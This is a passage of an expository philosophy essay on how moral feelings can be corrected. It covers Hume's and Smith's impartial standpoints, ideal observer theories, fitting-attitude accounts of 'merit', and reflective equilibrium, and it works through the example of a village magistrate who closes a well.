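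Ben-Moshe proposes a compromise. Everyone has several circles, and a ruler's may include a whole country. A judge first sympathises with some of the people in some of her circles, then compares her views with those of judges who started with other people. The woman knows what the aunt went through, the clerk knows how the magistrate talks in his office, and a doctor knows who fell ill. Each can also notice where the others' sympathies are stronger or weaker than her own. No single person attains the full and unbiased view, but the judges share an aim and can tell when a new fact brings them closer to it. This is good advice and solves most of the problems about information. It is less clear how the judges should settle a difference in feeling that remains after they talk, because each could say that the others' sympathies need adjusting.

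### Qualified judges

In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), Hume put more weight on who is judging. He thought that better judges of poems have good sense, delicate feeling, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Few people have all these qualities, in his view, and the joint verdict of those who do is the true standard of taste. Hume often compared moral judgement with taste, which raises the question of whether there could be qualified judges of character too.

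Here too, it is hard to pick out good judges without already knowing what is good, but Hume has a partial answer in a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste the same wine, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The company laughs at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key shows that both men have delicate palates, whether or not the wine is good. Similarly, the woman's neighbour might notice a trace of contempt in the magistrate's voice that others missed, and a letter might later prove him right. We can find out who reads motives well, who has seen many cases, and who reasons carefully without first settling any moral question.

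Prejudice is harder to identify in this way. A magistrate who favours his brother in court is prejudiced, but most of us would think a man cold if he treated his brother like anyone else at a family funeral. To say which partialities are prejudices, we need to know which are proper, which is a moral question. Delicacy also does not ensure that a judge approves of the right things, since someone who approves of malice may detect kindness as well as anyone.

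Hume could appeal to lasting approval as a standard for poetry. People admired Homer in Athens and Rome and still admired him in Paris and London two thousand years later, after local fashions had died out. But approval can also last because it serves a lasting interest. Slavery had respectable defenders in all four cities, and slave owners had an interest in approving of it throughout that time.

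Hume allows that even ideal critics may differ because of their age, temperament or country. Sagar (2025), in *Adam Smith, David Hume, and the Problem of Moral Relativism*, points out that we can calmly accept such disagreement about Mozart and Beethoven. But if two well-informed and experienced judges disagreed about whether parents may kill their infants, hardly anyone would call it a difference of taste.

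### Smith's imagined onlooker

*The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) shares much of Hume's theory. According to Sayre-McCord, both Hume and Smith distinguished what people actually approve of from what merits approval, and both used a privileged standpoint to identify what merits it. They disagreed about how the spectator's feelings arise. Hume's spectator starts with an idea of what another person feels, while Smith's imagines being in that person's situation and feels whatever the situation arouses in him.

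The two methods can give different results. We pity a man who has lost his reason and laughs and sings, though he feels no misery that could pass to us. We even pity the dead. We may also refuse to share a feeling that someone plainly has. If the neighbour hears the woman screaming at the magistrate without knowing why, he will side with the magistrate, whose danger is obvious. He can begin to share her anger only when he learns what provoked it.

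Smith thought that we approve of a person's feeling when we imagine ourselves in their place and notice that we feel the same. Sayre-McCord explains in *Sentiments and Spectators* that Smith applied this test twice to every action. To judge an action's *propriety*, we compare our imagined feelings with the agent's. The neighbour imagines being the magistrate, with a report of poison on his desk and villagers still drinking. If he feels the same alarm and the same urge to act at once, he approves. If he instead wants to ring the church bell and tell people first, the magistrate's haste seems to him out of proportion to its cause.

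To judge the action's *merit*, we put ourselves in the place of the people it affects and see whether we feel grateful or resentful. This second comparison depends on the first. Smith says we can't share a sufferer's resentment if we can enter into the motives of the person who hurt him. Someone who had to carry water from the river all summer has suffered a real loss, but the neighbour won't resent it on her behalf if he would have closed the well himself.

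Because the spectator compares how strong the feelings are, he can correct their strength as well as their direction. The woman might be right to resent the magistrate's silence, but not as strongly as she would resent a beating. A standard that sorted actions only into good and bad could not make this correction.

Smith's account also handles Cohon's first difficulty better. Sayre-McCord emphasises that for Smith we approve only of feelings we end up sharing, not of those we believe we would share in the other person's position. A corrected approval is therefore something the judge feels rather than a prediction. The drawback is that a judge who tries to imagine the magistrate's situation and feels nothing can't yet approve or disapprove. She can repeat what an impartial person would say, as Hume allowed, but she would be taking it on trust.

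### Looking at oneself

Smith thought that we begin by judging other people and soon discover that they judge us. We want their approval, but we can't have everyone's, and some of it is worthless to us because they have misunderstood what we did. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, gives the example of a child whose mother praises him for a drawing his brother made. The praise may please him at first, but he will probably come to want praise for something he drew himself. Later he may realise that his mother would praise anything he drew, and look for a judge who isn't related to him.

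On Smith's view, we come to want to deserve praise as well as to receive it, and we stop relying on spectators who are ignorant or have a stake in the matter. Since a well-informed, disinterested spectator may not be around, we imagine one, the impartial spectator, whom Smith identifies with conscience. When our interests conflict with someone else's, we should look at both "with the eyes of a third person" who has no special connection with either of us. Smith expected this to be humbling, because from that position each of us is only one of a multitude.

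If the magistrate consulted this spectator, he might notice that he had avoided a meeting partly because he disliked being questioned. The woman might notice that she would have forgiven her cousin the miller for the same silence. Neither would need new information about the well. They already knew these things about themselves but hadn't considered them as a spectator would.

Even the spectator is influenced by luck. If two men throw stones equally carelessly, he feels more resentment towards the one whose stone kills someone than towards the one whose stone misses. Sayre-McCord calls such reactions irregularities and notes that Smith defends them as useful. From Hume's general point of view, by contrast, we overlook accidents and judge a trait by its usual effects. So if a magistrate closes a good well by mistake, and an old man dies while fetching water from the river, the magistrate may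 deserve more blame by one standard than by the other. Anyone who wants to correct a feeling by taking an impartial position therefore has to decide whether to disregard luck.

### Self-deceit

People are worst at consulting the spectator when they most need him. Smith says that while we are angry or greedy, we can't see our conduct as anyone else would. Afterwards we could, but we would rather not, because it is unpleasant to think badly of ourselves. He compares examining our own conduct honestly to a surgeon operating on himself, and he blames this self-deceit for half the disorders of human life.

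Smith thought general rules were nature's remedy for "the misrepresentations of self-love". We form them when we are calm, by observing which actions we and others approve or condemn in particular cases. Later, when a passion makes our own case seem special, we can apply them instead of trusting our imagination. If the woman has always condemned people who spread rumours, she has a reason to stop before she repeats one about the magistrate, even though repeating it feels like a public service.

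A rule improves on memory of single cases because it is harder to reinterpret in a hurry. It is well suited to correcting one person's self-deceit, when what he feels now differs from what he and his neighbours feel when calm. If the neighbours are wrong too, the rule will repeat their mistake.

### Infanticide in Athens

Smith's own example of infanticide in ancient Greece is the hardest test of his theory. Greek cities allowed parents to abandon newborn children to die. Smith found this partly excusable among people too poor to feed both themselves and a child. Later Greeks had no such excuse and did it for convenience, but by then custom had made the practice seem normal, and Smith complained that even Plato and Aristotle supported it.

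Suppose an Athenian father asks what an impartial spectator would think of killing a newborn. He imagines a well-informed man from another street who has nothing to gain either way. This man grew up with the practice and approves of it. The father then consults the general rule against killing, but the people who taught him the rule all made an exception for newborns. Following Smith's instructions has therefore not corrected his judgement.

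Smith thought that custom has only a limited influence on moral feelings. In *Of the Influence of Custom and Fashion Upon Moral Sentiments* (Standard Ebooks), he says that custom will never reconcile us to the conduct of a Nero. He also argues that it corrupts particular practices but not people's general behaviour, since no society could survive if its members normally treated one another as the Greeks treated the infants they abandoned. That may be true, but it would show only that most of a society's moral feelings are sound, and wouldn't help a Greek father find out which ones aren't.

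Hume addressed the variety of moral practices in "A Dialogue", printed with his second *Enquiry* in 1751. The Rhine flows north and the Rhône south, but both rise in the same mountains and flow under the same gravity. Likewise, he thought, all peoples approve of what is useful or agreeable, and their practices differ because their circumstances and beliefs do. When they miscalculate, sounder reasoning can correct them. Sagar accepts that this answers the claim that morality is nothing but fashion, but he imagines a persistent critic who lives on the Rhine, where people bathe their infants, and learns that people on the Rhône drown theirs. The critic won't care that the rivers share a source, because he wants to know whether drowning infants is wrong even if it is useful or agreeable to those who do it, and why he should trust his own conviction if he holds it only because of where he was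 born. Sagar concludes that neither Hume nor Smith has a satisfactory answer.

### Spectators from elsewhere

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thinks Smith had at least the beginnings of one. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he distinguishes closed from open impartiality. Closed impartiality requires a judge to be fair among the members of one group, considering only their points of view. Open impartiality requires her to consider how things look to people outside the group as well. Sen credits Smith with the open kind and criticises John Rawls for relying on the closed kind, since Rawls derives his principles of justice from an imagined agreement among the members of a single society. Sen cites Smith on infanticide to show how a whole society may fail to see what is wrong with a practice until it has to answer someone who finds it strange.

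For Sen, outsiders can raise objections that nobody at home has thought of, but they don't decide the question. They may be ignorant or prejudiced themselves, and an Athenian would be unwise to adopt every Persian custom just because Persians recommended it. An outsider might ask the father why a child should lose her life for a convenience when he wouldn't accept the same reason for killing his nephew. He then has to find a relevant difference between the two children, and he may realise that he never had one in mind.

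This makes it much more likely that someone will find a local prejudice, but it works only if the father can be moved by the question once he hears it. The imaginary villagers could invite a stranger to explain what it is like to sleep in a ditch, listen politely, and still drive her out in the morning.

Ben-Moshe tries to explain why a Smithian judge couldn't rely only on a society's own standards. A *societal* impartial spectator applies those standards fairly and with knowledge of the facts. A *universal* impartial spectator judges the standards themselves by considering the interests and perspectives of everyone, without restriction. Local virtues, such as the degree of politeness that Russians or French people expect, may still differ within the limits that the universal spectator sets.

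He thinks people can get from the first spectator to the second by ordinary steps. A slave owner learns more about the people he owns and imagines himself in their situation, which changes his judgements of conscience about their interests. He can then imagine being one of them, with that person's history and attachments, and he comes to see their interests as equal to his own. Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, who captained slave ships and later became an abolitionist. In a pamphlet of 1788, Newton described sleeping safely in African houses that had only a mat for a door. He said that people who denied the captives' natural affections were misinformed, and he asked readers to imagine men seized from their homes who had never seen the sea and expected to be eaten.

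Newton is a useful witness because, like the captain imagined earlier, he had seen the hold of a slave ship. But he knew the main facts for decades before he published, and he kept sailing in the trade for several years after his religious conversion in 1748. Information and closeness to the victims evidently weren't enough to correct his judgement quickly. His faith, the growing campaign against the trade, or no longer earning his living from it may have helped. Ben-Moshe claims only that Newton's writing contains the elements of such a change, not that it proves the theory.

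This account may also be circular. We count Newton's change as a correction because it made him more impartial, so we seem to have assumed that impartiality is right. Ben-Moshe accepts this but says the assumption is modest. Even slave owners think that someone settling a dispute between two slave owners should be impartial. They are already committed to impartiality within some scope, and the theory explains the achievement of widening that scope instead of taking it for granted.

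The slave owner could answer that he is impartial among the people who count. To show that he is inconsistent, we need a premise about why slaves count too, and impartiality among slave owners doesn't supply one. His own feelings might, if he has any for the people he owns. Most slave owners probably did have some, and worked to suppress them. Smith's theory gives us a strong case against these men, who avoided imagining themselves in a slave's place because they feared what they would feel, but a much weaker case against a man who imagined it thoroughly and felt nothing.

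Smith's kind of sympathy could also extend well beyond human beings. We can imagine being in the situation of an abandoned infant, who has no opinion about her treatment, and we can do much the same for a calf. But if the spectator is "the representative of mankind", as Smith once called him, he does not represent the calf, and a reader who thinks he should will want to know why he represents only human beings.

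### Not knowing who you would be

Another way to remove the effects of position is to pretend not to know your own. Rawls called this the *veil of ignorance* and used it to choose principles for a whole society. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants to test whether it changes people's judgements about particular cases.

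One of the cases was the footbridge dilemma, in which a man can save five people from a runaway trolley only by pushing another person in front of it. Some participants first considered a version with a veil. They imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people whose lives were at stake, and said what they would want the man on the bridge to do. Behind this veil, each participant has a five in six chance of surviving if he pushes and a one in six chance if he doesn't. They then judged the ordinary version, which other participants judged without this preparation.

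Those who had reasoned behind the veil were more likely to approve of pushing. The researchers found similar effects when people decided whether a hospital should save more patients at the expense of one, what self-driving cars should do when they must endanger either a passenger or a larger number of pedestrians, and whether to give money to a more or a less effective charity. Further experiments provided evidence against some other explanations, such as that people were just repeating their first answer, or that any exercise in taking another person's perspective would have had the same effect.

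So the exercise changed people's judgements, but it isn't obvious that it corrected them. Participants judging the footbridge dilemma were already uninvolved onlookers of roughly Smith's kind, with no personal stake for the veil to hide. The veil gave them a different question, about which policy would best protect someone who might be any of the six. A person can want the man to push because that gives better odds of survival, and still think that he would wrong the one he pushed. Smith's spectator considers that person separately, by imagining being pushed to his death by a stranger and asking whether he would resent it. The veil treats six people's prospects as one person's chances, and so may remove something that an impartial judge ought to notice.

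The case for calling the change a correction is stronger when the judge does have a stake. Someone who expects to ride in self-driving cars has a reason to want them to protect passengers. A donor may prefer the less effective charity just because the people it helps live nearby. In 2021, Huang, Greene, Bazerman and two colleagues reported an experiment in which participants had to choose between an older and a younger patient during a ventilator shortage in the coronavirus pandemic. Older people might be expected to favour the older patient, and they found that reasoning behind the veil reduced this self-serving bias. Most of those older people would probably agree that their own age was a bad reason for their first answer. If so, the second answer is better by their own standard.

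The woman could try the same exercise. If she didn't know whether she would be the magistrate, a customer of his brother, her aunt or a child with a cup in her hand, she would certainly want someone to close the well. She would probably also want to be asked first, if there was time. But she would still have to decide how much risk of poison to accept in order to be asked, and her neighbour might accept less. Neither would be favouring themselves, since neither would know who they would be.

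## Ideal observers and fitting responses

Smith's spectator has no stake in what he judges, but in other ways he resembles whoever imagines him, so an Athenian's spectator may approve of abandoning infants. Normal observers may also share a feeling they ought not to have. Some sentimentalists respond by appealing to an ideal observer, who has no faults that could mislead him. Others ask whether the action deserves disapproval, rather than who would feel it.

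### Firth's ideal observer

The American philosopher Roderick Firth published the best-known account of an improved observer in 1952. In the definition that Ben-Moshe quotes, to apply a moral term to something is to say that "any ideal observer" would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. So if the woman says that the magistrate did wrong, she means that any ideal observer would disapprove of what he did. She need not think that such an observer exists. Firth gives him six traits:

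1. He is *omniscient* about non-moral facts. He knows what was in the water, who drank it and what the magistrate wanted. He can't also start out knowing which actions are wrong, because the definition would then be circular. Nor would it help to give him only the relevant facts, since we need a moral judgement to say which facts are relevant.
2. He is *omnipercipient*, meaning that he can imagine everything he knows as vividly as if he were perceiving it.
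3. He is *disinterested*. He wants nothing for any particular person or group, such as the aunt's family or the brother's customers.
4. He is *dispassionate*. He feels no jealousy, hatred or love towards particular people.
5. He is *consistent*, so he reacts in the same way whenever he considers the same action.
6. He is *normal* in all other respects.

The first five traits specify what the observer knows and which influences he is free from, but not what he cares about. An observer with all five who was indifferent to suffering could watch children drink poison without objecting. Firth relies on the sixth trait to give the observer ordinary human feelings.

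On this definition, nearly everyone can be wrong at once, because an ideal observer might disagree with them all. The definition also makes sense of why we value advice from informed and impartial people, and why we give up our own moral opinions when we trace them to self-interest or ignorance. The philosopher Richard Brandt included both points in a list of the definition's merits, which Kawall (2006) quotes in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*.

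David Lewis proposed a less godlike judge in his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989). He held that something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions, and that to value something is to desire to desire it. If the woman longs to see the magistrate humiliated but wishes she didn't, she desires his humiliation without valuing it. The ideal conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. To find out whether being consulted is a value, she would imagine in detail living under officials who always ask and under officials who never do, and then notice whether she desired to desire being consulted.

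Lewis uses "we" to mean the speaker and people like her in the relevant ways, so groups whose dispositions differ deeply may have different values. Firth wanted one standard for everybody, which is harder to defend.

### Ideal observers who disagree

Brandt objected in 1955 that two people could both fit Firth's description and react in opposite ways to the same action, because of past conditioning or different desires. Suppose the woman and her neighbour both become ideal observers. She grew up under officials who never listened to anyone, while he once saw an epidemic spread as a council debated. She still cares more about people having a say, and he cares more about speed, because Firth's traits remove attachments to particular people but not general concerns like these. If the two react differently, ideal observers would not all disapprove of the closure, nor would they all approve.

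The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses to disagreement among ideal observers. Brandt accepted relativism, so that the closure could be wrong relative to some ideal observers and not to others. Alternatively, we could require ideal observers to have more traits, until they all agreed. But the more traits we require, the less their reactions may have to do with what moves people like us.

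In *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, Taliaferro (2005) notes that Thomas Carson developed a version of the theory that allows for disagreement among ideal observers, but Taliaferro has argued that there is no reason to expect any. We cannot consult an ideal observer, so we can only look at whether actual people agree more as they learn more and have less at stake. They often do when someone poisons a well out of malice, but we have less reason to expect it when an official saves lives without asking anyone. Ideal observers might then settle some questions and leave others open. We could still correct many judgements, though perhaps not the woman's or her neighbour's.

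### Can we know what an ideal observer would feel?

Sayre-McCord argued on Hume's behalf that human beings can't become ideal observers or even anticipate their reactions. Kawall replies that we can predict what ideal observers would feel without becoming them, just as we can predict how a bat will behave without being able to echolocate. He also thinks critics have mistaken a theory of what makes actions right for a set of instructions. Ideal observers can still approve of a father who runs into a burning house to save his child without stopping to think about them.

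Kawall grants that an omniscient observer's reaction to a white lie could depend on something that would never occur to us, such as the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, but he says nobody has given us a reason to take this possibility seriously. Well-informed and admirable people don't pay attention to such things. His example is Dorothy Day, who helped to found the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933. She knew a great deal about poverty and worked against it throughout her life. Kawall thinks it unlikely that more information or greater virtue would have made her give up the cause.

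He admits that our predictions will sometimes be wrong, especially when an action has hidden motives or distant effects. We shouldn't blame people for missing what they had no way to learn, so he distinguishes a right action from a justified one. If the magistrate is careful but closes a good well because of a false report, an ideal observer could consider the closure a mistake and still think him justified.

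This answers the charge that the standard would be useless, but it helps less if the woman and her neighbour make different predictions. They can't check their predictions by watching an ideal observer, as they could with a bat. Kawall would reply that someone can be reliable without being able to prove it, and that people who used Hume's general point of view would also disagree about who had reached it. He recommends that people who disagree share information, talk to others who may notice their biases, and learn from moral exemplars. Learning from an exemplar requires recognising one, and people in the imaginary village may most admire the man who has driven out the most strangers.

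### Neutral traits and moral traits

If we describe the ideal observer in moral terms, we need to know something about morality before we can use him as a standard. Kawall considers defining the observer as virtuous, and acknowledges that this requires an independent account of the virtues. If a virtuous person is just someone who approves of what is right, the definition is circular.

If we describe the ideal observer in morally neutral terms, he may approve of the wrong things. According to the encyclopedia, Russ Shafer-Landau worries that such an observer might approve even of ethnic cleansing. Shafer-Landau concedes that he can't prove this of every neutral description, and a follower of Hume has some reason for optimism. If our firmest moral feelings are those we have when we are close to impartial, a fully impartial observer would probably share them.

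The imaginary villagers give us some reason to doubt this optimism. Suppose they dislike anyone who lives away from his birthplace. This dislike isn't directed at any particular person or place, so a disinterested and dispassionate observer could have it. Vividly imagining a stranger sleeping in a ditch might make this observer relent, but might also please him. We can exclude him by saying he isn't normal, but that brings back the ambiguity of "normal" that the ideal observer was supposed to remove.

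Impartiality also faces the charge of circularity, because it already seems to be a moral ideal. Taliaferro responds that philosophers disagree about whether it is morally desirable, so it can't be an obvious moral ideal. But people can choose a trait for moral reasons even if others dispute those reasons. A better reply is that we can define a lack of ties to particular people without using moral words, so the definition itself isn't circular. We would still need a reason to prefer an observer without such ties over one who loves his family.

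### Why improve the observer at all?

In 2005, David Enoch asked why someone who thinks that attitudes make things valuable should prefer idealised attitudes to actual ones. A woman who wants to know the time has reason to make sure that her watch has a good battery, because the time doesn't depend on what her watch shows. If the time were whatever her watch showed, any reading would be right, and she would have no such reason to change the battery. Similarly, if her disapproval makes an action wrong, it's unclear why it should be calm, informed and impartial.

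She could answer that we trust calm, informed and impartial people more. Enoch thinks this practice makes most sense if we all assume that there are moral facts for them to discover. The encyclopedia suggests that she could give Hume's practical reason instead, that it keeps us from constantly contradicting other people. But that is only a reason to share some standpoint, whether or not it is ideal.

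In 2009, David Sobel argued instead that someone who wants an option because of a false belief doesn't really want that option, but only what she takes it to be. If the aunt reaches for a cup of poisoned water, she wants clean water and believes that the cup contains it. We can say that drinking from the cup is bad for her by the standard of her own desires, without assuming any independent facts about what is good. The woman's anger may be similar. If she disapproves of a man who closed a good well for money, and the magistrate did no such thing, her disapproval never fitted him.

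Sobel's answer gives Hutcheson a good reason to correct beliefs about consequences and motives, but not to remove the observer's loves and hatreds. The woman can be partial to her aunt without being mistaken about her. Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked the different roles idealisation can play. In his view, theories that base a person's good on her attitudes do require idealised attitudes, though not in the way most of their defenders suppose.

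### Carlsmith's many idealised selves

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) questions whether there is one ideal self to consult. He considers the view that something is valuable for a person because she would value it after some process of idealisation. This view works well enough for simple factual mistakes, like the aunt's. But people's values also conflict, and the process is supposed to resolve those conflicts too. If each of us already had a complete and consistent set of values, others could consult it without imagining an ideal version of us. Since we don't, the process has to help form our values, and different processes may form different ones.

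Carlsmith points out that a being with full information about everything would need a mind far larger than a human one, though full information seems a natural thing to ask of an ideal observer. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who recommends a universe full of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light off one another. This being can explain the appeal only by saying that it is a bit like happiness. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies. He would agree with the being if he became it, but he doesn't know whether that is a reason to trust it.

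His more ordinary example is a novel that turns altruists into egoists. It contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Its readers think it opened their eyes, but an altruist who hasn't read it may think it brainwashed them. Neither side can appeal to an independent truth about values, since the view under discussion denies that there is one. A person might also end up with different values if she read the same books in a different order.

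Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing a process. The first is to find one that is best whatever the person now thinks. Full information is the most plausible candidate, but information alone isn't enough for her to resolve a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake.

She could instead use the process she actually favours. But she may be torn between several, and if her opinion about processes settles everything else, nothing can show that this opinion is mistaken. If following a process she trusted meant giving up something she cherished, she might reasonably begin to doubt the process.

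She could instead use the process that an idealised version of herself would favour, but she already needs a process to identify that version. It isn't enough that a process produces someone who endorses it, because successful brainwashing would do that too. She could appoint a committee of copies of herself to check every step, but then she might want a second committee to check the first, and so on without end.

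Carlsmith allows that a wide range of idealisation processes may agree on some things. Hardly any plausible idealised version of him would want to spend its life eating as many bricks as possible, so he can call that a mistake. Where the idealised versions differ, he concludes that a person has to choose which to trust, and that in choosing she partly creates her values rather than discovering them. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self.

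The woman can imagine one version of herself who has spent ten years among the families that used the well, and another who has spent ten years running a village. Both know every fact about the closure, but they disagree about it. Choosing the one who agrees with her now wouldn't correct anything. If she has a good reason to choose the other, that reason is her standard, and it didn't come from either of them. Carlsmith thinks such choices needn't be arbitrary but admits he hasn't worked out how they can avoid it. Without an account of that, it's hard to say how she could choose badly.

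### Eliciting and meriting

McDowell starts by distinguishing what elicits a response from what merits it. A coat stand may elicit amusement from someone who has breathed laughing gas, but it doesn't merit any, because there is nothing funny about it. Similarly, the closure might elicit disapproval from everyone in the village without meriting it.

On this view, a moral judgement can be mistaken however many people share it. If slavery merits disapproval, the lone reformer was right to disapprove of it, and if he had approved like everyone else, they would all have been mistaken, so we don't have to find out how slave owners would feel if they were improved.

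In the encyclopedia's formula, something has a value if it merits a certain response, or if any virtuous person would respond to it in that way in ideal circumstances. The obvious objection is that "merits" is itself an evaluative word. Someone who doesn't know what is wrong is unlikely to know what merits disapproval or who is virtuous. McDowell accepts this because he isn't trying to define values in neutral terms. He calls the response and the quality "siblings", neither of which comes first.

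Danger is a useful comparison. François Schroeter argues that we can explain danger without mentioning fear, as a likelihood of harms such as bodily injury. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson reply that danger and the likelihood of bodily injury don't match. A person who pierces her ears injures her body without being in danger, and someone can be in danger of losing his savings. They think inquiries into danger are ultimately about whether fear is fitting, although asking whether something could kill or injure us is a good rule of thumb.

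Wiggins explains how a feeling and a quality can develop together. People begin by laughing at certain things and calling them funny. They then notice what those things have in common, such as surprise or good timing, and start to criticise one another's laughter, for example when someone laughs only because his employer told the joke. As they learn from this criticism, they come to enjoy subtler jokes and tire of crude ones, so what they count as funny changes too. Moral disapproval may have a similar history. People who began by resenting anyone who hurt them learned to distinguish accidents from malice, and later to object to unfairness that involved no malice.

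Wiggins's account describes how people learn to judge better than any theory on which they consult an imagined ideal observer. But learning this way doesn't guarantee that they judge well. The villagers could refine their contempt for strangers over many generations, until they could detect the faintest foreign accent and had dozens of words for degrees of foreignness. Each generation would criticise the previous one for missing something. Wiggins could say that nothing about the strangers merits contempt, but he would be making a moral judgement of his own, not reporting how far the villagers' sensibility had developed.

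### A cruel joke

Suppose the magistrate stammers. When he stands up to read the notice closing the well, someone in the crowd says, loudly enough for him to hear, that they'll all die of thirst before he finishes. The joke is quite funny, but it is also cruel, and anyone who laughs will hurt him.

D'Arms and Jacobson warn against confusing whether an emotion fits its object with whether it would be good to feel it. The joke's timing and its connection with the well bear on whether amusement fits. The magistrate's embarrassment is an excellent reason not to laugh, and perhaps a reason to wish one weren't amused, but it doesn't make the remark any less witty. Conversely, if a tyrant threatens to shoot everyone who isn't amused by his pun, his audience has a strong reason to be amused, but the threat doesn't make the pun any funnier.

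Philosophers say that the threat is the *wrong kind of reason* for amusement. Some, including Allan Gibbard, say that it is only a reason to *want* to be amused, and that people can respond to it only indirectly, for instance by trying to think of a better pun. Either way, a theory that says something is funny if there is enough reason to be amused by it has to exclude such reasons.

D'Arms and Jacobson exclude them by looking at how an emotion presents its object. Envy, their main example, presents a rival as having something desirable that one lacks, and presents this as bad. If a colleague gets the promotion a man wanted, his envy may be fitting because she has the post and it is a good one. His envy may also be petty and harm relations at work. Those are reasons for him not to envy her, but they don't affect whether the emotion presents her situation accurately.

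The distinction helps with the conflict among Hutcheson's four answers. The woman's quarrel with the magistrate was making her miserable. This gives her a reason to stop disapproving, or at least to think about something else, but it has no bearing on whether he deserves her disapproval. The same holds if the villagers prosper because they all approve of the same things. But if she learns that he had the water tested and had no time to call a meeting, these facts about what he did can show that her disapproval was unfitting.

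Amusement is a clearer case than disapproval, because moral objections to laughing are separate from whether a joke is funny. With disapproval, moral considerations can bear either on whether the response is fitting or only on whether to disapprove. The fact that the magistrate ignored the villagers is a reason to think he acted wrongly, whereas the unkindness of condemning a grieving man is only a reason not to condemn him now. Most people can tell these reasons apart, but a sentimentalist still has to say what disapproval presents an action as being.

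### Does disapproval presuppose the idea of wrong?

The obvious answer, that disapproval presents the action as wrong, is circular, because disapproval then fits an action if the action is wrong, and an action is wrong if disapproval fits it. Someone who doesn't know whether the magistrate did wrong can't use this answer to find out.

McDowell made a similar charge against expressivists, who explain moral judgements as expressions of disapproval. If they have to use the idea of wrongness to pick out the right sort of disapproval, they haven't explained that idea. Kauppinen (2009), in *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem*, reviews several attempts to pick out this disapproval without using the idea of wrongness. A. J. Ayer spoke of a special ethical feeling, but no single feeling seems to be present whenever people judge that something is wrong. Blackburn has suggested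 that moral attitudes are those we want to keep and want others to share. Alexander Miller objects that someone might feel this way about his dislike of Wagner's music.

According to Gibbard, to judge an action wrong is to accept norms on which it makes sense to feel guilt and anger about it. Kauppinen replies that someone can accept such norms for the wrong kind of reason. He wonders whether Bill Clinton might have privately thought his affair harmless, yet thought it appropriate to feel guilty for his family's sake, so that he could apologise sincerely. Another possible problem is that, as Shaun Nichols argues, children can tell moral violations from merely conventional ones before they have a concept of guilt, although researchers have seen possible signs of guilt itself in children as young as 22 months.

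Kauppinen's solution is to identify moral disapproval by how it typically arises. In his example, Paul helps John to move house and carries John's new television up the stairs. When Paul moves, John refuses to help because he would rather stay at home and watch the television. Someone who hears about this imagines being in Paul's place and feels something like Paul's anger. She then corrects for her own peculiarities by asking whether any informed and unbiased person in Paul's place would be angry too. If so, she comes to disapprove of John, and her disapproval is moral.

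This avoids the circle if the initial anger doesn't already contain the thought that John did wrong. Kauppinen chooses anger over resentment for this reason, and a toddler or a dog can plausibly be angry without any idea of wrongness. People also make moral judgements instantly, or without feeling anything. He treats these as dependent on judgements that people reach in the fuller way, much as we can recognise a forged signature only because there are real ones. When an action has no victim, the judge must also imagine an onlooker's reaction.

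If he is right, sentimentalists can say what moral disapproval is without first saying what is wrong. But he says he is explaining what it is to *think* something wrong, and that whether the thought is correct is a separate question. If the imaginary villagers went through his process and concluded that any sensible person in their place would be angry with a man who sheltered a stranger, they would be making a moral judgement, but it could be a terrible one.

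Smith had an answer to the question Kauppinen sets aside. He complained that philosophers who spoke of fitting affections never gave a precise measure of fitness, and he thought that only the impartial spectator's feelings could provide one. According to the encyclopedia, Kauppinen has since developed this into a test that also excludes the wrong kind of reason. An attitude is fitting only if a suitable ideal judge would approve of both having it and acting as it naturally prompts us to act. Admiration, for example, prompts us to imitate the person we admire. If a dictator will kill a hundred people unless someone admires him, the judge may want that person to admire him but won't want anybody to follow the dictator's example.

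This gives "merit" a definite meaning, but it brings back the ideal judge and the questions of which traits he should have and why his feelings matter. If the woman and her neighbour leave merit undefined, they must argue about whether the magistrate's haste deserves disapproval, and each must rely on other moral judgements they already accept.

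## Reflective equilibrium

If they do this systematically, they will be using a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. A person collects her moral judgements and proposes principles that would account for them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever is less credible, and she continues until her judgements and principles agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, take its popularity as a sign that it suits many philosophers' inclinations.

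### Goodman, Rawls and Daniels

Nelson Goodman described the method in 1955 to explain what justifies the rules of deductive and inductive reasoning, not moral judgements. He argued that we amend a rule if it allows an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. He admitted that this is circular but thought the circle was virtuous.

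John Rawls named the method and brought it into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He started from *considered judgements*, which a person makes when she has the ability, opportunity and desire to judge well. She must know the relevant facts, judge without hesitation, have nothing to gain or lose by the answer, and not be frightened or upset. For example, a woman who judged a magistrate while her aunt was crying should set that judgement aside and see what she thinks on a calmer day.

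Suppose she still thinks that he should have consulted the village, and proposes the principle that officials must always ask people before acting on their behalf. That principle condemns the steward, whom she admires. If she is surer of the principle, she withdraws her praise. If she is surer of her judgement of the steward, she amends the principle, perhaps to say that officials must ask whenever there is time. She then tests the new principle against her other judgements.

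Rawls distinguished a narrow version of the method from a wide one. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person finds the principles that best fit her initial judgements and changes only the few judgements that conflict with them. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for and against them, and she may change her mind completely. Rawls treated even his firmest convictions, such as his opposition to religious intolerance, as only provisionally fixed. He doubted that anyone could reach wide equilibrium, since that would require considering every plausible principle and every relevant argument.

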